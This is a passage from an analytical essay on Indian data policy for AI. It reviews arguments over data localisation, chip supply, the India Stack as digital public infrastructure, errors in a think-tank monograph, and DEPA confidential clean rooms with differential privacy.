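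Jyoti Panday, who works on internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote *Sovereign data strategies* for ORF America in January 2025, a week after the draft Rules appeared. The essay divides India's policy into restricting data, through localisation rules and bans on foreign services, and accumulating it, by encouraging people and institutions to create and share data. It concentrates on the restrictions, and its examples go well beyond storage. India blocked TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese apps in 2020 on security grounds. In 2022 it told providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, to keep customer records for five years, and NordVPN withdrew its servers from the country.

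Panday's main argument is that storing data in India does not give Indians permission to use it, although policymakers often assume that it makes the data easier for them to use. If the government specified health records under rule 13(4), a large hospital chain could no longer send its records to a model running in the United States and would have to pay for one running in India. A start-up in the same city that wanted the records to train a diagnostic model would still need the hospital's cooperation and, in most cases, the patients' consent. Panday adds that data stored abroad isn't necessarily out of reach for Indian regulators and start-ups, and would prefer that India negotiate reliable access with other governments.

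Panday expects small and medium-sized firms to bear most of the cost, though the essay gives no figures. Large companies can afford to build data centres in India, while smaller ones may lose access to data and services they need for AI. A small firm doesn't need to build a data centre if it can rent space in one in India, and Panday reports that Google already let Indian organisations store data and run one of its Gemini models locally. The cost should therefore be highest where no supplier offers the service in India, or where only one or two do and can charge high prices.

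Panday also notes that Reliance stood to gain from localisation. It was building a very large data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat and wanted government incentives for companies that set up AI data centres. Akash Ambani, the chairman of its telecoms arm, Jio, had argued strongly for keeping Indian data in Indian data centres. Other companies lobbied against localisation. The Centre for Internet and Society's *US pressure threatens to weaken data-localisation mandate in India's landmark data-protection bill* quotes a US-India business group saying in 2019 that its members opposed it.

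ORF has donors on both sides of this dispute. Reliance is by far its largest donor, and Mastercard, the company in ORF's example, is a small one. ORF's comments opposed a rule of the kind Ambani favoured, and ORF America published Panday's criticism of the policy. On this issue, neither text matched Reliance's commercial interest.

### The case for localisation

Panday and ORF's submissions give little space to the arguments for localisation, some of which are strong. Indian courts and regulators can enforce an order more easily when the servers and the staff who run them are in India. If a foreign government cut off a service or a company left, the data would still be in India. That matters for bank records and hospital files, which the country needs every day. These arguments support localisation for a few critical kinds of data, and rule 13(4) could be used that way if the committee is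 selective.

The foreign-surveillance argument for localisation depends on who owns the data centre. Keeping records in India makes them harder for a hostile state to collect through its own companies, which was India's stated worry about the Chinese apps. It gives much less protection against the United States if the operator is American, because the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Critics cited by Srinivasan and Chhel also argue that localisation can raise security risks. To avoid foreign legal orders, India would need Indian operators as well as data centres in India, and would have to accept any weaker security or higher prices that came with them.

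Localisation also creates demand for data centres. Panday cites expansion by Amazon and local operators, and Lenovo's plan to make AI servers in India. It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused, since companies want servers near India's hundreds of millions of internet users anyway. Panday also cites the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on data centres in its 2025 financial year, which is misleading because that was its worldwide budget, not an investment in India.

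### Foreign chips

To train AI models, a data centre needs specialised processors, which India buys from abroad. Panday describes the government's AI mission, a programme of 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), as a plan to lease computing power to Indian developers at prices the government sets. By early 2026 the mission offered more than 38,000 processors. Private data centre companies supply them and the government subsidises the rent, but the chips come from American designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Reliance, the most prominent advocate of keeping data in India, is also working with Nvidia on what it calls national AI infrastructure.

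Indian developers have used this computing power to build their own models. In February 2026 Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, announced two language models that it had trained from scratch on Nvidia chips obtained through the mission. The larger has 105 billion parameters (numerical weights). Rule 13(4) was not in force, so it can't have contributed, and the payment data covered by the Reserve Bank's rule is of little use for training a model in Hindi or Tamil. Sarvam's models are evidence that subsidised computing helps. They also show that an Indian company could train a large model without a general localisation rule, although local records might still help with specialised models for medicine or lending.

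The supply of chips depends on decisions in Washington. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could import without special permission. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main limits took effect. Chips already installed in India would have kept working under the rule, which is an advantage of having data centres at home. But a localisation rule that pushes more AI work into Indian data centres also increases India's need for American chips.

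## The India Stack as a base for AI

In August 2024, ORF and the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore held a one-day event on digital public infrastructure (DPI). The resulting book, *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, edited by Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), has three main chapters, each by a different pair of authors. The editors discuss AI in the conclusion, but their case for AI depends on how well the existing systems work.

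### A middle way with five principles

The editors place India between two other approaches. In some countries, private companies own the main platforms and keep users inside "walled gardens". In others, the government picks the technology, builds the systems and delivers the services. The editors write that in India, the state and its regulators set the legal and technical framework, and companies build services on it. They compare this to a railway on which the government lays the track and others run the trains.

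The comparison fits UPI only loosely. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, isn't a government department. Ten banks, several of them state-owned, promoted it, and by 2016 it had 56 member banks as shareholders. But Aadhaar belongs to a statutory authority. The "middle way" therefore covers quite different arrangements, and a person with a complaint deals with a different kind of body in each.

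Manisha Rathi and Anulekha Nandi set out five principles, or *sutras*, that they think a system must follow to count as DPI:

- People control how others collect and use data about them.
- Systems work with one another through open standards, so users can change provider.
- Law and technical design enforce the same rules, which the authors call "techno-legal" regulation.
- No private company gains a monopoly.
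- Nobody can turn the system into a tool of surveillance, exclusion or coercion.

Rathi and Nandi don't trust law to uphold these principles, because people can break laws and manipulate regulations. They also want "conscience keepers", such as universities, think tanks and non-profit bodies, to investigate whether a system still follows its principles. They think the government and the system's owners should not do this themselves.

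Outside scrutiny is a good idea, but the paper gives the conscience keepers no right to see records and no power to order a remedy. Its examples also show how much law matters. The paper says that legal changes answered early worries about Aadhaar by making it non-mandatory, and it praises the Aadhaar authority for deleting authentication records after six months. The Supreme Court imposed that limit in 2018; until then, the authority's regulations had allowed five years.

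It would also be hard to keep a conscience keeper independent. Sharad Sharma, one of the two panellists at the session behind this chapter, co-founded iSPIRT, the volunteer-run technology think tank that conceived DEPA. ORF is the kind of body meant to fill the conscience keeper's role, but its largest donor, Reliance, owns a company that the chapter presents as a success story.

### Errors in the figures

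That company is the telecoms operator Jio. Rathi and Nandi write that in 2016 Jio used Aadhaar to sign up customers in ten minutes and gained over 100 million subscribers "within a week". They give no source, and it took Jio about 170 days to reach 100 million, from September 2016 to February 2017. Doing so in a week would have meant adding almost 10,000 customers a minute. Jio also offered free calls and data during those months, which were at least as good a reason to join as quick registration. It is also an odd example of DPI preventing monopoly, since it later became India's largest mobile operator.

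Several other figures need correcting.

| Claim in the monograph | Problem |
|---|---|
| UPI handles over 15 million transactions a month | Another chapter gives 16.73 billion for December 2024, so the authors probably meant 15 billion |
| UPI had processed 16.6 billion transactions "by October 2024" | This can't be a running total, because December 2024 alone exceeded it |
| PhonePe and Google Pay process over 93% of UPI transactions | The cited article gives 93% for the top three apps |
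| 99.9% of adults have Aadhaar "as of May 2025" | The cited article dates from July 2022 |
| Aadhaar began in 2019 | A footnote to the same passage has the correct year, 2009 |

The conclusion's figure of 500 million UPI transactions a day is sound, since the December 2024 total works out at about 540 million a day. None of these mistakes undermines the claim that UPI is enormous, but a reader who relied on the first one would underestimate UPI's scale by a factor of a thousand.

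### Two apps on a public network

Pramoth Kumar Joseph and Tanusha Tyagi explain why the state needs companies to build on DPI. Governments struggle to hire technical specialists and tend to offer everyone the same service, while companies compete to make theirs convenient. For UPI, private firms designed the apps, put QR codes in shops and offered cashback to new users. Joseph and Tyagi conclude that companies will stay involved only if they can make a profit. They also admit that competition among UPI apps narrowed to a few large players. The spending that attracted users also narrowed competition, because a small firm can't match a large one's cashback.

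The monograph's best criticism of DPI comes from Anuradha Sharma and Basu Chandola. (Chandola also led ORF's comments on the draft DPDP Rules.) They distinguish competition *in* a market, where firms offer rival versions of the same product, from competition *for* a market, where a newcomer displaces the product altogether. They find UPI weak on both counts. PhonePe and Google Pay handled over 85% of UPI transactions in 2024, and the Reserve Bank authorises only NPCI to run UPI, so nobody can set up a competing operator.

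They go too far in ruling out any competition for the market. People can still pay by card or cash, and they mention the Reserve Bank's digital rupee, although it will use UPI's QR codes. UPI users are also less trapped than members of a closed network, because someone with PhonePe can pay someone with Google Pay and can switch apps without changing banks. But this makes the concentration more troubling for the theory of DPI, because interoperability was supposed to stop a few firms from dominating and failed to do so even though it worked as designed.

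NPCI's response is a rule that no app may handle more than 30% of transactions. It has repeatedly postponed enforcement, most recently on 31 December 2024, when it extended the deadline to the end of December 2026. It has done so because PhonePe and Google Pay would have to give up at least 25 percentage points of their combined share to reach 60%, the most that two apps could hold under the rule. At the volume of December 2024, that is more than four billion payments a month. NPCI would have to turn users away from apps they chose, or hope that rivals win them over.

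Sharma and Chandola recommend assessing a system's effects on competition before building it. That would be useful for AI, where the largest developers already have most of the money and computing power. However, in the same chapter they advise that inclusivity should not "dominate" revenue, which is hard to reconcile with Rathi and Nandi's insistence on the public interest.

### What AI could do for the India Stack

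Srinivasan and colleagues give AI one paragraph in their conclusion, and ORF later held an event on AI and DPI in January 2026. The editors think AI could make public systems easier to use by translating and assisting users, and safer by detecting fraud. India already has a public translation platform, Bhashini. A voice assistant built on such a service could let a farmer who can't read ask in Bhojpuri why a subsidy hasn't arrived.

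These uses are plausible, and speech and translation models are now good enough for many of them. But the editors offer no trials or error rates, and errors matter more on a system of this size. If a fraud detector wrongly blocked one in a thousand of UPI's 540 million daily payments, it would stop 540,000 genuine payments a day, and each payer would need a quick way to have the decision reversed. A translation error could be harder to notice. If an assistant misstated how many months of bank records a lender wanted, the tailor applying for a loan might agree to share far more than intended.

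### Training a model on data nobody can see

The editors' second argument is that DPI can support AI. Banks, hospitals and public agencies hold records that could train useful models, but they can't just hand them to developers. Account aggregators share data one consent at a time, which suits a loan application but not training a model on millions of people's records. India is therefore developing an extension, DEPA 2.0, built around *confidential clean rooms*, secure computing environments in which a developer can train a model on data without seeing it. Microsoft's *FoodSecurity CCR* (2022), a set of research slides, already described clean rooms as DEPA's next stage.

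iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* and the posts published with it explain the procedure. Suppose three banks let a start-up train a model that predicts whether small borrowers will repay, and the tailor's loan is among their records.

1. The banks and the start-up sign an electronic contract. Software can read it, and it specifies the datasets, the permitted purpose and the privacy limits.
2. Each bank strips out names and account numbers, encrypts its dataset and uploads it. The start-up supplies its model, also encrypted.
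3. The clean room starts up inside a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the cloud company that owns the computer can't look inside.
4. The hardware issues an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of what code is running and where. The clean room can decrypt the data only if this and the other checks succeed.
5. The clean room combines the three datasets and trains the model, adding random noise as it does so.
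6. The trained model and a set of logs leave the clean room. The data doesn't. Only the start-up can decrypt the model, and auditors can inspect the logs.

The noise is necessary because a secure room doesn't stop a model from memorising its training data. The method is called *differential privacy*. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes the tailor's record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

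P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the tailor can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the finished model gives away almost nothing about the tailor. If ε is 5, the limit is a factor of 148, and the guarantee means little. Each round of training uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget", and training must stop when the budget runs out.

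More noise protects people better but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy can suffer most for small groups, because noise easily hides a pattern that appears in only a few hundred records. A developer who can't look at the data will also find it harder to notice errors, for example that one bank recorded late repayments as defaults. iSPIRT proposes that intermediaries called *data collaboratives* clean and catalogue the datasets first, which means the developer has to trust their work.

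### Does a clean room remove the need for consent?

iSPIRT maintains that clean rooms eliminate the need for consent to share data, because nobody transfers raw data to a third party. This is doubtful under the DPDP Act. Training a model on personal data is processing wherever it happens, so the banks would still need a legal basis for this new use of the tailor's loan record.

De-identified training data may still fall under the Act, though DEPA's designers could argue otherwise. iSPIRT itself warns that people can often reverse de-identification by combining datasets. If a tailor is the only borrower in a small town with a loan for a sewing machine, removing the name won't do much to hide the tailor's identity. Neither the Act nor the Rules exempts data because it is held in a clean room.

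The policy argument is stronger than the legal one. iSPIRT volunteers answer critics who want individual consent for AI training in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* and related posts. They cite a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask every patient for permission. Of the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not, presumably because the sickest patients were the hardest to ask. A registry based on consent alone would therefore have badly understated how dangerous strokes are.

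That is a good reason to let medical researchers use records without individual consent, under independent supervision, but a much weaker reason to let a company train a commercial credit model the same way. iSPIRT accepts that developers must still obtain consent where the law requires it, which is hard to reconcile with its broader claim about clean rooms.

### How far the pilot has got

In July 2025 Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that India was piloting clean rooms, citing an August 2023 newspaper article co-written by iSPIRT's Sharad Sharma. iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the page for the public code, describes the training software as "work-in-progress" and warns against using it in production. The software comes with five demonstrations. Three combine data from several providers and cover COVID-19, brain tumour scans and credit risk. The other two use standard image collections with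 no personal data. The interactive version requires a Microsoft Azure account.

The tools suit small, specialised models better than large language models. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* lists fine-tuning of language models (further training an existing model on new data) as a planned feature.

A related system, which applies models instead of training them, is already in commercial use. A financial technology firm sends a customer's encrypted details to a clean room that holds a bank's customer list, and learns whether the person already has an account there. iSPIRT reports over two million such checks in the first two weeks, 99% of them completed in under a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms can work quickly at scale, but only weak evidence that they can do so for training, which is a far more complex task than looking someone up in a list.

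MeitY officially backed the training scheme on 30 October 2026 in a draft handbook it prepared with iSPIRT. Abrar (2026) reports in *India's DEPA Framework* that pilots in finance and healthcare are planned, so the government was still preparing to test the idea more than three years after iSPIRT's supporters began promoting it.

According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the handbook estimates a potential gain of $500 billion in "AI-driven value" for India's GDP by 2030. That looks high beside the projection the monograph's editors cite, that all of India's DPI will contribute 2.9 to 4.2% of GDP by 2030. The top of that range would be $336 billion of the $8 trillion economy they hope for by then. The two estimates may measure different things, but the scheme has no completed training pilot, so it is a weak basis for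 either.

### Is AI like payments?

UPI and Aadhaar are cheap to share. Once the network exists, one more payment costs almost nothing and doesn't interfere with other payments. The rules are also fixed, and both banks can check whether a payment reached the right account.

AI computing is different because a processor training one company's model is unavailable to everyone else until the job ends, so somebody has to decide who gets it and at what price. In a December 2025 white paper, the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser called for wider access to computing power, datasets and models. Subsidised processors help, but the government must keep paying for them as demand grows and the chips age. In iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4*, the group's volunteers concede that capital and computing power are "clearly not our strong points" and put their hopes in India's data, talent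 and market.

The results are less certain too. If a credit model wrongly rejects the tailor, there is no second ledger to check for the mistake. The lender sees repayment only on the loans it made, so it may never learn that the tailor would have repaid. An open standard can specify how to send an application to a model, but it can't ensure that the model's decision is correct.

The comparison works better for the rules of data sharing. iSPIRT points to a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements and connecting their systems. A standard contract and clean room could shorten that work considerably, much as UPI spared each bank a separate arrangement with every other bank. iSPIRT is right that this could be valuable even though others invented the components.

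Its volunteers also assert that "protocols beat platforms every time". UPI is a poor example of that, because two platforms carry most of its traffic. Open access to hospital data could likewise entitle many developers to use it but leave only a few companies able to afford the processors, engineers and marketing needed to profit from it.

### Exclusion, surveillance and accountability

SFLC.in and IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, criticise India's DPI for exclusion, surveillance and weak accountability, concerns that also apply to AI. Joseph and Tyagi list a 2025 IT for Change paper on recovering the "public" in DPI in their references, but their chapter doesn't discuss its criticisms.

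Exclusion would begin with the data. The monograph's editors report that 77.5% of Indians over 15 had a bank account in 2022, up from 15% in 2011, which still left more than a fifth of them out of any dataset that banks could supply. A credit model trained on bank records would have the least data on the people DPI is supposed to include. ORF's principles of interoperability and individual control offer them little help, because both apply only to people who already have records to move or control. Lenders would need to keep another way to apply, in which a person can consider other evidence.

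Clean rooms partly address the surveillance objection by making it harder for staff at a company or ministry to browse raw records. But differential privacy protects the people in the training data, not the people the model is later used on. A welfare department could train a fraud model without exposing any records and then use it to score every claimant in a state. Abusive profiling of this kind would violate ORF's principle against "weaponisation", but the principle can't stop an agency that the government has exempted from the DPDP Act.

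Rathi and Nandi would rely on the monograph's conscience keepers for accountability, whereas DEPA's designers have chosen a non-profit self-regulatory organisation called Samyog. In the system already in commercial use, Samyog approves the clean-room code and governs access to the decryption keys. iSPIRT calls it neutral, and keeping the keys away from both the bank and its partner is a real safeguard. But Samyog can only check that the approved code ran. If that code contains an unfair model, the logs will still show that the contract was followed. A rejected borrower would need someone who can examine the model's decisions and order the lender to reconsider, and neither Samyog's role nor the conscience keepers would provide that.
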